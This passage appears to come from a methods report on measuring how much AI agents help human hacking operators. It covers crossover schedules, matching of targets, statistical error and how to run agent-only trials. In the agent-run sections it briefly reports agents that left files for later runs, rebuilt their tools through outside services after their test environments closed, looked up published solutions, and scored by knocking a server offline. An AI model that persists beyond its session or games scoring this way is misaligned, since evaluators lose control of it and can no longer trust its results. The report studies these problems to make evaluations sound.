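METR has listed several ways to redesign the experiment. Shorter, more intensive studies with higher pay might persuade more people to follow the assignments. Setting the tasks centrally would stop developers from holding some back. METR could also assign each developer to use AI for every task or for none, but it expects this to put off even more people and give less precise results. It also lists observing ordinary work, testing agents without people, and using questionnaires. METR has since run a survey, a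 method that METR (2026) calls a flawed but useful complement to other evidence.

A hacking laboratory sets the tasks, so operators can't leave out the targets they most want help with. They can still refuse to join, or put in little effort when working alone. The laboratory should record why people decline, because an experiment that loses the most committed users of agents will probably understate what those users can do with them. High pay and a short solo attempt would make refusal less likely.

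### A crossover with tasks in fixed positions

A planned study of defensive work shows how a balanced schedule can still leave carryover. *Helpful or Harmful?* (Biolo, Tezza and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models help developers repair vulnerable code. Participants receive a faulty Python program and some visible tests, and the researchers then run hidden tests to check whether the repair removed the weakness. The main study will recruit 60 freelance developers and divide them into two groups. Each developer will do two training tasks and four test tasks.

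| Group | Training, tasks 1 and 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 | Task 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Manual, model | Manual | Model | Manual | Model |
| B | Model, manual | Model | Manual | Model | Manual |

Biolo and colleagues piloted the materials with eight PhD students, who produced 16 repairs in each condition. Eight repairs passed every test with the model and seven without it, while average time fell from 15.6 minutes to 13.8. These differences are too small to show whether the model helped. The pilot was more useful for finding faults in the procedure. Twelve of the 32 attempts reached the 20-minute limit, so the researchers raised it to 30. They also made the instructions stricter because one participant had used a different model installed on their own computer.

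The design is inspired by Taguchi's orthogonal arrays, which are tables for varying several factors at once in a balanced way. *Observation-Driven Configuration of Complex Software Systems* (2010) traces these arrays to Latin squares and uses them to choose which software settings to test together. Unlike a program, which an experimenter can restart between tests, a developer remembers the previous task.

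Biolo and colleagues state that their design neutralises carryover and learning effects. It does neutralise learning that is the same in both conditions. One group does each task with the model and the other does it without, so a difficult task or a general improvement over the session doesn't favour either condition.

It is wrong when carryover differs between the conditions. The conditions alternate throughout, including from the last training task to the first test task, so every manual test task comes straight after work with the model, and every test task with the model comes straight after manual work. If carryover affected only the next task, the estimate would include the full difference between the two kinds of carryover, twice as much as in the two-attempt crossover. With the hacking example's figures, the error would be 10 points. If carryover lasted beyond the next task, the error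 would be 5 points.

The researchers reduce one source of carryover by choosing test tasks with four different types of vulnerability, so a participant can't reuse the same repair. But participants can still carry habits from one type to another, such as reading code the way the model does or no longer checking it carefully after relying on the model.

The training tasks are another complication because they involve the same types of vulnerability as tasks 3 and 4 but not tasks 5 and 6. If task 1 corresponds to task 3 and task 2 to task 4, participants also practise each type in the same condition in which they later encounter it. A good result with the model on task 3 could then mean either that the model helped with that repair or that the participant had learned how to do it from the model during training.

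The fixed positions don't bias the average comparison between conditions, but they make the tasks hard to compare with each other. Tasks 5 and 6 come late in a session of about three hours and have no matching training. If participants do worse on them, the cause could be fatigue, lack of preparation or harder tasks. Biolo and colleagues acknowledge that fatigue balances out across the group but not within each participant.

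Three changes would improve the schedule without adding any tasks. Half of the participants could follow the order manual, model, model, manual, and the other half model, manual, manual, model. The four test tasks could also rotate through the four positions across participants. The training tasks should resemble either all of the test tasks or none of them.

### Random allocation, skill and replacements

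A balanced schedule still needs a fair way to assign operators to groups. The laboratory should generate the assignment list by computer before recruitment starts and hide it from anyone who recruits or assesses operators. A recruiter who knows that the next place is in group 1 might save it for someone who seems good at working alone. Operators can know from the start that they will work in both conditions, but they should learn the order only after agreeing to take part and finishing the warm-up.

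Participants shouldn't be able to choose their order, even indirectly. In Meta's experiment, they picked their own sessions. If everyone in a session had the same order, people who preferred certain days or times would be grouped together. Randomly assigning individuals to an order within each session avoids this.

With only 40 operators, the laboratory should also balance the groups by skill. Suppose 16 are experts and 24 are novices. If the laboratory assigned 20 people to each order at random, ignoring skill, the chance that one order would get at least four more experts than the other is about one in three. Such an imbalance matters less for comparisons within operators, but it could badly distort a comparison of first attempts alone.

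To prevent this, the computer can make separate random lists for experts and novices, in blocks of four. Each block contains one place in every group, so each group ends up with four experts and six novices. Staff who know the block size can work out the last place in a block, which is another reason to hide earlier assignments from recruiters. Results on the solo warm-up target are probably a better way to sort people than the self-reported experience Meta used. The laboratory must measure skill before assigning anyone, so that help from the agent can't affect the measurement.

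To keep this balance, a replacement for an operator who drops out should have the same skill level, follow the same order with the same targets, and complete both attempts. A newcomer who did only the missing second attempt would lack the practice that other operators gained from their first.

The laboratory should keep the first attempt of anyone who drops out afterwards, because it still belongs in the first-attempt comparison. It should also report how many people left each group and whether they had succeeded, since recruiting replacements doesn't remove the bias from dropout.

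Recruiting extra operators from the start is easier. If the laboratory lost the same proportion of people as Meta did, it would need to schedule about 55 to finish with 40. Rounding up to 56 gives 14 in each group. The laboratory should fix that number in advance, because stopping as soon as the results look convincing would introduce another bias. The groups will probably still finish with unequal numbers, so the laboratory should apply Shi and Ye's averaging method to each target as well as each order.

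The laboratory also needs a rule for technical failures. If the agent goes offline, only team attempts stop, and operators who were due to work with it second get a longer break between attempts than everyone else. A spare day for all four groups would let the laboratory postpone both conditions together. If the agent fails after an operator has seen the target, restarting on the same machine would give the operator a second look at it, so the laboratory should have a reserve target ready.

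## Matching the targets

The four-group schedule can balance any two targets, but it can't stop operators from using what they learned on the first target against the second. How much they can reuse depends on how similar the targets are. Two servers with the same badly configured service would probably be about equally hard to break into, even with different accounts and addresses, but anyone who had broken into one would know what to look for on the other. If the targets are a web application and a server with different weaknesses, operators can reuse much less, but one target may be far harder than the other.

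### What an unequal pair does to the results

Suppose the web application (X) is 20 points easier than the server (Y) in every condition. The averages are the same as in the original example.

| Condition | Success on X | Success on Y | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 40 | 20 | 30 |
| Agent alone | 50 | 30 | 40 |
| Team | 60 | 40 | 50 |

The next table shows the estimates from three schedules, assuming the agent's solo runs are split evenly between the targets and there is no practice effect or carryover.

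| Schedule | Human alone | Team | Augmentation | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every team attempt on X, every solo attempt on Y | 20 | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| Every team attempt on Y, every solo attempt on X | 40 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Half of each on each target | 30 | 50 | 20 | 10 |

Giving the team the easier target doubles both estimates, and giving it the harder one reduces both to zero. Balancing the targets cancels the difference in difficulty. A small imbalance adds little error. If 22 of the 40 team attempts were on X and 18 on Y, with the solo attempts the other way round, the estimate of augmentation would be off by 2 points.

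Even in a balanced experiment, an unequal pair of targets slightly reduces precision, because part of the difference between each operator's two results comes from the targets. With the earlier values of s = 0.5 and r = 0.4, a 20-point gap between the targets adds roughly 13% to the variance, about as much as losing 5 of the 40 operators would. An analysis that accounts for the target can recover most of the lost precision.

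Balancing doesn't help when the solution transfers from one target to the other. Suppose the two targets are equally hard but so similar that half of the operators who break into the first can reuse their route on the second, while everyone else has the usual chance of success. On second attempts, teams then succeed 57.5% of the time and operators alone 47.5%. The gap is 10 points instead of 20 because more operators bring a working route from a team attempt than from a solo one. Even with all four groups, the crossover estimates augmentation at 15 points instead of 20 and synergy at about 14 instead of 10.

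A laboratory that has to compromise should therefore accept some difference in difficulty between targets to keep their weaknesses different. But different weaknesses can lower r, and a fall from 0.4 to 0.2 would raise the number of operators needed by a third.

### Parallel versions in hacker studies

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a US government agency that funds research for the intelligence services, has paid for an unusual number of experiments on hackers. Its ReSCIND programme investigates whether defenders can exploit attackers' cognitive biases, and IARPA's *ReSCIND Data Sets* lists more than 20 studies. They compare hackers with and without a psychological manipulation, rather than with and without AI. Several studies used the same people in both conditions, so the researchers needed comparable targets where attacking one wouldn't reveal how to attack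 another.

Charles River Analytics, a research company, ran five of these studies, each with 34 participants and two one-hour sessions. *Challenges and solutions in using virtual testbeds to study hacker cognitive constraints* describes how the team built two versions of every scenario, each with a control form and a treatment form. The developers finished and debugged one version, copied it, and changed the copies. They removed any information participants could use directly in the other version, without changing the behaviour they wanted to measure.

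In some studies, the versions had different network structures and files, while in others, participants had to steal a different type of data. The developers used a small language model to write many of the documents on the simulated machines, so that they didn't have to reuse a recognisable public collection. Two developers could do most of the work on a scenario in two to four weeks. Charles River Analytics' *CIRCE Study 3* (2025) adds that participants couldn't bring their own tools or previously written scripts, a rule that a laboratory comparing humans with AI should copy.

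The team found no order effects in three of the first four studies. In the other, on base rate neglect (the tendency to ignore how common something is), the order of the versions had a small but statistically significant effect on one of five performance measures. With about five measures in each of four studies, about one significant result would be expected by chance alone. This was also the study whose versions used different exploitable services, but a single result isn't enough to link that difference to the order effect.

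The absence of other order effects is only weak evidence that nothing carried over. With 17 people in each order, a comparison between orders would reliably detect only differences of about one standard deviation or more, which is nearly 50 percentage points when the outcome is success or failure. The comparison is also a poor test of whether the versions were equally hard, because everyone attacked both, so a harder version would lower the overall results of both orders by the same amount.

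Charles River's participants received timed hints, which appeared as messages from teammates. The hints suited the researchers' aim of getting nearly everyone to the stage where the manipulation took place. In an experiment on synergy, however, hints would raise the success rates of weaker operators and could hide a difference in difficulty between the targets. Recording how far people got is a better way to learn from those who fail. *CIRCE Study 5* (Guarino, Bhat and colleagues, 2025), the last of the five studies, examined participants' choices at five points along the attack.

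SRI, a research institute, used less similar pairs. *SaikoCTF* (Denker, Tinnel and colleagues, 2025) describes four online competitions in which each participant had ten challenges. Each bias had two challenges, A and B, with similar objectives, and each challenge had one version with the manipulation and one without. Two groups of participants went through the control and treatment conditions in opposite orders.

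Here the researchers found differences that seem to come from the challenges themselves. In an analysis of how long 170 participants spent on the vulnerable path, the factor "challenge", presumably version A or B, was statistically significant, while the psychological manipulation fell just short of significance. In an analysis of confirmation bias, the challenge also mattered, though less than the manipulation.

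Both versions in the confirmation-bias pair tested whether people would cling to misleading evidence, but they required different hacking skills and had different network layouts. In version A, participants could log in to a machine but had to gain administrator rights. In version B, they had to notice a file-sharing service that let anyone in. If version A always came first, the difference in results between the versions would also include any practice effect.

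Neither project settles how similar the two targets in a pair should be. Charles River's copied scenarios were probably closer in difficulty, but its paper doesn't compare success on the two versions. In SRI's pairs, solving one challenge revealed less about the other, but the challenges differed measurably. That difference is acceptable if each challenge appears equally often with and without the manipulation.

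A third project in the programme avoided matching. *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT) Experiments* (Beltz, Doty and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments, each with 19 or 20 attackers who spent two eight-hour days on the same basic network. The first experiment included manipulations, the second omitted them, and the third used refined versions. The project needed only one network design, but differences in results between the experiments could also come from their different recruits, dates and procedures. For example, the second experiment added hourly questions about participants' reasoning and mood.

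### Two different challenges with and without an LLM

The closest published example to the laboratory's crossover comes from reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its source code. In *Decompiling the Synergy*, a paper presented in February 2026, Basque, Doria and colleagues gave 24 novices and 24 experts two challenges in random order. Each participant had help from an LLM on one challenge, chosen at random, and worked without it on the other.

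One program was a server that communicated through its own protocol, and the other stored encrypted files. Participants could read the code but not run it. They explained in writing how to obtain the flag. The researchers scored each explanation from 0 to 8 and calculated an "understanding rate" by dividing the score by the time taken.

Novices averaged 0.04 points per minute without the LLM and 0.07 with it. Basque and colleagues report an improvement of about 98%, which must come from unrounded figures. Novices with the LLM were statistically indistinguishable from experts, who gained little from it. Basque and colleagues also give 0.06 as the novices' unaided rate, but this figure is close to the average of the other two and may combine both conditions.

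The available models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which mostly summarised or renamed parts of the program when asked. Current agents can do far more, so the results are a poor guide to what an expert would gain from one today. The design is still useful because it takes the opposite approach to Charles River's copied scenarios.

#### Does a different challenge remove carryover?

Basque and colleagues state that random assignment and two "vastly different challenges" ensure that exposure to one challenge doesn't affect performance on the other. The claim is largely right for knowledge specific to one target. Knowing the server's commands and account names would help little with the file manager, and a complete solution to one wouldn't solve the other.

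Even here, both programs protect an administrator's secret with a guessable key. A participant who had found this weakness in the first program might look for it sooner in the second.

The claim doesn't hold for other kinds of carryover. Participants also learned how to use the analysis software and what a good written answer looked like, and neither depends on which program they analyzed. Random ordering balances that practice effect, but not what participants learned from the LLM. Someone who had watched it identify standard algorithms might search for them when later working alone.

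Reliance on the LLM could also carry over from one program to the next. One expert admitted to working faster and less carefully with the LLM, and to missing important details as a result. Copying and reliance bias the estimate in opposite directions, so the novices' estimated gain could be too high or too low. Fatigue was probably less of a problem, since participants could take a break of any length between challenges.

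Everyone had the LLM on exactly one challenge, so each person's condition on one challenge determined their condition on the other. The researchers nevertheless describe the two assignments as independent. Their tests also treat results with and without the LLM as independent samples, although the same 48 people contributed to both.

#### Were the challenges equally hard?

Basque and colleagues took care to match the difficulty of their two challenges. With help from a panel of 13 experts and from some novice volunteers, they estimated that experts could solve either challenge within an hour and novices within two. The programs had 26 functions each, with 427 lines of code in one and 461 in the other, and scored almost equally on a standard measure of how hard code is to understand. Afterwards, 87% of participants agreed that the challenges were similarly difficult.

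Among attempts without the LLM, the researchers found no statistically significant difference between the challenges in scores (p = 0.68) or understanding rates (p = 0.47), and concluded that they were similarly difficult. The challenges look less equal in the table of averages, which seems to combine attempts with and without the LLM.

| Group | Score on the server | Score on the file manager | Minutes on the server | Minutes on the file manager |
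|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 5.38 | 4.21 | 64.6 | 69.3 |
| Novices | 3.79 | 2.46 | 70.7 | 69.9 |

Both groups scored more than a point lower on the file manager, on an eight-point scale. The times were much closer, but participants decided when to stop, so similar times may only mean that people were willing to spend about an hour on each target.

A non-significant test result is not evidence that two targets are equally difficult. With about 24 unaided attempts at each target, the test would reliably detect only differences of about 0.8 standard deviations or more, which is 40 percentage points for a success-or-failure outcome. A laboratory could get a non-significant result even if attempts succeeded 30% of the time on one target and 55% on the other. It should instead report the estimated difference with a confidence interval.

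Alternatively, the LLM may have made roughly equal challenges unequal. Participants consulted it about 940 times on the server and 580 on the file manager, perhaps because more of them had access to it on the server or they found it more useful there. The scoring may also have contributed, since naming standard algorithms, which the LLM did well, was worth three points on the server and two on the file manager.

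### A procedure for matching

The laboratory can start by listing the steps from first access to the flag for each target, and the skill each step requires. Two targets with the same number of machines can differ greatly in difficulty if one has a single obvious weakness and the other requires an operator to connect three clues. Software measures such as lines of code don't capture this difference, because they also count parts of a program that an attacker never needs to understand.

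The list then shows what to keep equal and what to change.

| Feature | Keep equal or change? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Number of necessary steps | Keep equal | Each extra step is another chance to fail |
| Time an expert needs | Keep equal | The same time limit should be equally demanding |
| General skill level | Keep equal | Novices and experts should have a chance on both |
| Kind of weakness | Change | A known route should not work twice |
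| Names, accounts, addresses and files | Change | Notes from one target should not help on the other |
| Tools and instructions | Keep equal | Otherwise part of the difference comes from the equipment |
| Amount of standard and custom code | Keep equal where possible | The agent may find one much easier than the other |

Surface details matter even when the weaknesses differ, because a familiar login page or folder name may lead an operator to waste time looking for the same weakness again.

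People who will not take part in the main experiment should then try the targets without the agent, under the same time limit as in the experiment. For each target, the laboratory should compare how many people break in, how long they take and the last step they complete. The comparison of speeds should include people who run out of time, because the average time of those who succeed can be similar even if far fewer succeed on one target.

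A small pilot can detect only large differences in difficulty between targets. With 20 people on each target and success rates near 30%, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in success rates extends about 28 percentage points in either direction. Narrowing that to 10 points would take about 160 people per target, more than most laboratories could recruit for the experiment itself. The last step each person completed is often more informative than the success rate. If 15 of 20 people get stuck at the same step on the server and nobody gets stuck at a comparable step on the web application, the laboratory knows what to change even though it can't measure the difference precisely.

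The pilot should also test whether solving one target helps testers solve the other. Some testers can attack X and then Y, and others Y and then X. Afterwards, the laboratory can ask them what they reused and check their answers against the command logs. If someone breaks into Y within minutes with the method that worked on X, the targets share a shortcut that the designers may have missed. Testers should be free to attack in ways the designers didn't intend, because a forgotten default password could make a target that was meant to be difficult trivial to break into.

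The check also includes a search for public solutions. A target copied from an old competition may have a published walkthrough that an operator could find with a search engine. Newly written targets are safer, but their designers may have borrowed a vulnerable program whose weakness is well known, so the search should cover the software and the weakness as well as the target's title.

After changing a target, the laboratory should pilot it again with new people, because the first testers already know too much about it, and then leave both targets unchanged for the whole experiment. If a serious fault appears halfway through, correcting it would mean that early and late operators attacked different targets. Switching everyone who hasn't started to a reserve target would at least make the change visible in the results.

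### Equal for people but not for the agent

Tests with operators working without AI show only how hard the targets are for people. One of them may be much easier for an agent. Direct evidence from 2026 comes from Tang and colleagues' competition, in which challenges that were hard for people were not always hard for agents. Sperisen and colleagues' agent also solved challenges that participants in the RAND trial had almost never completed, so two targets that seem equally impossible to people may both be easy for a recent agent.

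Basque and colleagues' results suggest that two programs of equal length could take people the same amount of work even though one is much easier for a language model to analyze. Compared with experts working without the LLM, experts with it were more than twice as fast on four functions that contained common algorithms, such as a standard method of encoding data, but took at least three times as long on two functions with custom code. A language model was trained on many examples of standard algorithms, but it has to work out custom code from the program itself.

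False leads from an LLM can also affect one target more than the other, even though they don't make the target itself any harder. Three participants reported a nonexistent weakness in the server after the LLM suggested it. They spent at least three times the average time on the functions concerned, and Basque and colleagues note in their slides that all three submitted an incorrect solution early.

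Other differences come from how agents work. An agent can check hundreds of files without getting bored, so a target that is slow for people may be quick for the agent. A program that needs a graphical display can stop an agent that only has a command line, as happened in Tang and colleagues' competition. The agent may have learned a published solution during training that the human participants would never have read. It may also refuse to continue on a target that looks more like a real attack than the others do.

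These differences matter even when operators alone do equally well on both targets. Suppose operators succeed on 30% of attempts at each target, while the agent succeeds on 20% at X and 60% at Y, and the team on 40% at X and 60% at Y. The averages are the usual 30% for operators, 40% for the agent and 50% for the team. But augmentation is 10 points on X and 30 on Y, so a schedule that put every team attempt on Y would overstate average augmentation by 10 points. Synergy is 10 points on X and zero on Y, so the overall figure of 10 points would not show that adding an operator to the agent makes no difference on Y.

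The laboratory should therefore run the agent on both targets before finalising the pair. It should record the agent's success rate on each target, the step where failed runs stop, and any refusals. It can also start some runs with only the target's name and a short description to check whether the agent recognises the target. If the agent names the weakness before looking at the machine, it has probably seen the solution.

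The agent doesn't have to be equally successful on both targets. Using only targets that suit people and agents equally would exclude cases where one can make up for the other's failures, and teams may gain most in those cases. The laboratory can afford enough extra agent runs to measure any gap precisely. But it should replace a target if the agent already has the answer.

### Two targets are a small sample

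Even a perfectly matched pair includes only two of the systems that hackers attack. Recruiting more operators makes the estimates for those two targets more precise but adds no information about others. If an agent happens to be especially useful on the chosen web application and server, testing a thousand operators on them won't reveal that it is less useful elsewhere.

Psychologists face the same problem when people respond to a set of words or photographs chosen from many possible ones. *Statistical Power and Optimal Design in Experiments in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* (Westfall, Kenny and Judd, 2014) treats both the people and the stimuli as samples. When everyone responds to the same stimuli, adding participants usually raises the chance of detecting a real effect only toward a maximum below 100%. That maximum depends on the stimuli and can be very low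 when there are few of them.

Applied to the laboratory's crossover, the idea adds one term to the variance. Let m be the number of targets and τ the standard deviation of augmentation from one target to another. If the targets are a random sample and the schedule is balanced, then:

variance of average augmentation = 2s²(1 − r)/N + τ²/m

The first term shrinks as the number of operators (N) grows, but the second shrinks only with more targets. The second term depends on how much the agent's benefit varies between targets. Differences in difficulty that are the same with and without the agent don't add to it, because balancing cancels them.

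The RAND trial suggests that it can vary considerably, since only the easiest chain left much room for a gain. Nobody has measured τ for a representative set of hacking targets. The next table assumes τ = 15 points and no carryover. As before, s = 0.5, r = 0.4 and each operator makes only two attempts.

| Operators | Targets | Typical error in average augmentation, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 2 | 13.7 |
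| 400 | 2 | 11.0 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 10.6 |
| 40 | 10 | 9.9 |
| 400 | 10 | 5.5 |

For a conclusion about hacking targets in general, 40 operators spread over ten targets are better than an unlimited number on two. With only two targets, the chance of detecting a true average augmentation of 20 points could not exceed about 47%, even if the laboratory knew τ. In practice it would have to estimate τ from two results, which are far too few to do that well.

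The laboratory can use ten targets without giving any operator more work, by arranging them in five pairs and assigning eight operators to each pair, two in each of the four groups. The results for any one target would be very imprecise, but the average would cover a much wider range of weaknesses. The main drawback is the work of building, piloting and checking eight more targets. The targets in a pair can still be slightly unequal, because the schedule balances each pair separately.

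The extra targets must differ from each other. Ten versions of one badly configured server would add little, because an agent that does well on one would probably do well on all. Likewise, a scenario and its copy may be closer to a sample of one than of two. The laboratory should decide which systems it wants its conclusions to cover, list their main kinds of weakness, and choose targets with those weaknesses before seeing how well the agent performs.

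If the laboratory can test only two targets, it can still draw a conclusion about those two. The τ²/m term then disappears, and the original error of 8.7 points for 40 operators applies. The laboratory could report that the agent raised success by 20 points on this web application and this server, but it would need further experiments to show that operators gain as much on other systems.

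## Running the agent-alone condition

Once the targets are final, the laboratory needs the success rate of the agent working alone on each target. The agent does not have to be included in the four-group schedule, because every run from a clean start counts as a first attempt.

### Pairing the agent with people by target

The crossover pairs each operator's two results, but the agent's runs don't correspond to particular operators. The agent's runs and the human attempts share only the target, so the laboratory should calculate the agent's success rate on each target, subtract it from the team's rate on that target, and average the differences.

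Suppose again that the web application (X) is easier than the server (Y). The agent alone succeeds on 50% of runs at X and 30% at Y, and the team succeeds on 60% and 40%, an average of 50%. If X is quicker to restore, the laboratory might complete 30 agent-alone runs there and only 10 at Y. Pooling all 40 runs gives the agent 45%, so synergy appears to be 5 points instead of 10. Averaging the agent's rates on the two targets gives 40%, however many runs each target had.

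The order of the agent's runs matters only if something else changes during the experiment. The company hosting the model may update it, so the laboratory should do a few runs on each day the operators attend. If the agent's success rate jumps halfway through, the team condition probably changed too.

### What has to match the team condition

The procedure is short:

1. Use the same model version, settings, instructions and software as in the team condition.
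2. Set the same targets, goal, and time or cost limit.
3. Provide every tool available to the team that a program can operate.
4. Before each run, restore the network and erase the agent's memory, notes and shared files.
5. Decide in advance how many runs to do on each target.
6. Report every run, including crashes, refusals and runs that reach the limit.

If operators bring a tool that the agent lacks when it works alone, the measured synergy will include the tool's benefit. Likewise, a person who stops a stuck program, as one did in Tang and colleagues' competition, may add nothing that a simple time limit couldn't. Meta's *Autonomous Offensive Cyber Operations*, a guide to testing agents without people, sets default limits of 100 turns for the model and five minutes for each command, so that one stuck command can't use up the whole run.

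If operators can use a search engine in the team condition, the agent should also have one when it works alone. The laboratory should block published solutions in both conditions, because agents sometimes find answers online. CAISI, a centre at the US standards agency NIST that tests AI models, searched its records for such cases and found three for GPT-5 and one for o3 on a set of 40 capture-the-flag challenges.

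Both conditions also need the same definition of success. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) requires that an agent succeed at a task if and only if it has the ability under test, and that it receive a positive score if and only if it succeeds. CAISI found that a model had received a positive score without real success when it took a server offline but did not use the intended weakness. The laboratory may accept unintended routes, but then it has to accept them from operators as well.

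Equal time limits are hard to arrange because agents often finish early. If an agent gives up after two hours of a four-hour limit, an operator in the team condition would tell it to continue or start again, which a short script could also do. With the success rates above, at least one of two independent runs would succeed 75% of the time on X and 51% on Y, an average of 63%. A team that succeeds 50% of the time would then have a synergy of −13 points instead of 10. The laboratory should let the agent restart automatically until the time limit and treat everything it does in that time as one run.

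### What one run can leave for the next

Repeated runs are separate attempts only if nothing useful survives between them. Suppose the agent breaks into the server 30% of the time, but the first successful run leaves behind an account that every later run finds and uses. The expected success rate is then 61% over 5 runs and 88% over 20, so extra runs, which would normally make the estimate more accurate, move it further from 30%.

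In real tests, Sperisen and colleagues saw one model build on another's progress. *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?* (Casheekar and Tangirala, 2026) cites a UK AI Security Institute report of an agent that left instructions and files, which later runs found and used. It also cites a case in which an agent used public online services to rebuild its tools after its temporary test environments had closed. Deleting the test machine is not enough if the agent can store things elsewhere.

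The next table lists the main places to check.

| Where | What may remain | Before the next run |
|---|---|---|
| Target | New accounts, changed passwords, uploaded files | Restore it from a saved copy |
| Attacking machine | Scripts, recovered passwords, unfinished jobs | Replace it with a new copy |
| Agent's software | Conversation history, memory, notes | Install it afresh |
| Shared storage | Files and messages from other runs | Give each run its own storage |
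| Outside services | Uploaded tools or notes | Block access |

Meta recommends using each pair of attacking and target machines only once, which deals with the first two rows.

Human sessions can also affect the agent's solo runs. An operator might work out how to enter the server and save the steps in the agent's notes. If the laboratory uses the same installation for those runs, the agent's 40% will partly reflect that operator's work, and synergy will appear too small. The notes could help the next operator's team too, so each operator also needs a fresh copy of the agent.

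Restoring a machine before the previous run's actions have finished may not protect the next run. Casheekar and Tangirala showed this by replaying fixed sequences of actions without a model. In each pair of runs, the first asked a service to change a stored value, and the service did so up to a quarter of a second later. When the runs shared storage, the change altered the second run's score in 150 of 200 pairs, which were all the pairs with a delay. It altered none of 200 when each run had separate storage, and none when the researchers waited for the change to finish, restored the old value and checked it. They built the delays into the test, so these counts don't measure how common the problem is. A hacking agent could cause the same problem by leaving a long job running on the attacking machine while staff restore only the target.

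Delays also affect scoring. The same test recorded 50 successes out of 200 when the result was checked as soon as the run ended, but 200 when it was checked after every operation had finished. The laboratory can avoid this ambiguity by counting an attempt as a success only if the agent or operator submits the flag before the deadline.

Generating a new flag for each run also helps the laboratory detect a failed reset, because an agent that submits an old flag must have found it in leftover material. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) similarly recommends hiding random values in places that an honest solver has no reason to read. CAISI once found a solution in a configuration file that its agents could open. A random value hidden in that file would have shown in which runs the agents had read the file, if they repeated the value.

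Some companies may want an agent that remembers its earlier jobs. The laboratory can test such an agent, but the whole series of jobs then counts as one observation, as Casheekar and Tangirala point out. Measuring how much results vary would therefore take several series, each starting with an empty memory.

### Variation between runs and between targets

A single run is weak evidence because agents choose partly at random, and an early difference can lead to a very different result. Abdelnabi and colleagues recommend running an agent several times on the same task and reporting the spread and the worst results as well as the average.

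Suppose the agent succeeds in 10 of 20 runs on target X and 6 of 20 on target Y. The standard errors of these rates are about 11 and 10 points, and the standard error of their average, 40%, is 7.6 points. The team's success rate is about as uncertain, so using only 20 agent runs per target adds noticeably to the error in the team's estimated lead over the agent. The table shows this effect for an unbiased crossover with 40 operators.

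| Runs per target | Standard error of the agent's average | Standard error of team minus agent |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15.2 | 17.1 |
| 20 | 7.6 | 11.0 |
| 100 | 3.4 | 8.6 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 7.9 |

A hundred runs per target is a sensible aim when runs are cheap. Beyond that, only more operators would make much difference.

More runs on the same targets, like more operators, reveal little about how the agent would do on other targets. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) separates the variation between a model's repeated answers to the same question from the variation caused by the choice of questions. Suppose the agent's success rate has a standard deviation of 25 points across targets. The average from 40 runs on two targets then has a standard error of about 19 points as an estimate of the agent's success on hacking targets in general. Unlimited runs on the same two targets would lower that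 only to about 18, but spreading the 40 runs over 20 targets would lower it to about 9.

An analyst who treated the 40 runs on two targets as 40 different targets would get a standard error of less than 8 points. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* found the same kind of mistake in two popular tests with groups of related questions, where the correct standard error could be over three times the simple one.

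The usual formula for a confidence interval also fails when almost every run has the same result. If the agent succeeds 20 times out of 20, the formula gives an interval with no width. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against such formulas with fewer than a few hundred data points. The Wilson interval, which works better in small samples, is 84% to 100% in this example.

Choosing the best result after the fact can also overstate what the agent can do. If a laboratory tried 12 versions of the agent ten times each, and every version had a true success rate of 40%, the best would score about 65% on average. The team would then seem to do worse than the agent. The laboratory should choose a version on the practice target, use it in the team condition, and measure its solo success in new runs.

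### Nine models on two challenges from a human study

In *Humans vs. Machines*, Doria, De Rosa and colleagues (2026) made the most direct published comparison of repeated agent runs with people on the same hacking-related tasks. They ran nine models five times on both the server and the encrypted file manager that Basque and colleagues had given to 48 people, for 90 runs in total.

Doria and colleagues matched several parts of the setup to the human study. The agents used the same reverse-engineering program as the participants, through 61 commands, and could read the code but not run it. The instructions described the challenge without suggesting a strategy. Each run ended with a written explanation, which another model, GPT-5.1, graded on seven yes-or-no questions. Three people checked a sample of 200 judgements, and GPT-5.1's grades matched their consensus 94.5% of the time.

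For each challenge, the researchers compared the agents with the ten people who had earned the most points per minute. They used a non-inferiority test with a margin of one point out of seven. An agent passed only if the data ruled out, at the usual 5% significance level, that its true average was more than one point below the people's.

| | Server | File manager | Within the margin? |
|---|---|---|---|
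| Ten highest-ranked people | 6.7 | 5.5 | |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 6.8 | 6.0 | On both |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.6 | 6.0 | On both |
| Kimi K3 | 6.6 | 6.2 | On both |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6 | 2.2 | Not on both |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.2 | 3.4 | Not on both |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.2 | 3.2 | On neither |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.2 | 2.0 | Not on both |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 0.0 | 2.4 | Not on both |
| Llama 3.3 70B Turbo | 0.0 | 2.0 | Not on both |

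The three models that passed both challenges took 10.5 minutes on the server and 11.1 on the file manager. The ten people took 75.0 and 46.6 minutes, although the researchers had selected them partly for speed.

Doria and colleagues set every model's "temperature" to zero, which makes its choice of words as predictable as possible. Results still varied a lot for some models. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 2.2 points on the server with a standard deviation of 2.2, so a single run could have made it look very weak or quite capable. But GPT-5.5 Pro scored exactly 6 in all five runs on the file manager. Because the spread can differ this much, a laboratory has to do some runs before it can know how many an agent needs.

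Averaging different models would also have been misleading. GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 5.2 on the server and failed the test as a group, even though two of the three passed individually.

The software around the model also made a large difference. When the researchers put the program's entire reconstructed code into the instructions, Gemma 4's average on the server rose from 3.2 to 6.8. If a laboratory gave a model like this the whole program in the team condition but made it fetch the code piece by piece when working alone, most of the resulting "synergy" would come from how the code was presented.

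The results don't show how these agents compare with people working alone. Each of Basque and colleagues' participants had an LLM on one of the two challenges, and Doria and colleagues ranked all 48 people on each challenge, so some of the top ten had probably used an LLM. The top ten are also a demanding standard. The average for all 48 was about 4.2 on the server and 3.2 on the file manager, well below the three best agents. Measuring synergy requires the average for the same kind of people who work in the team.

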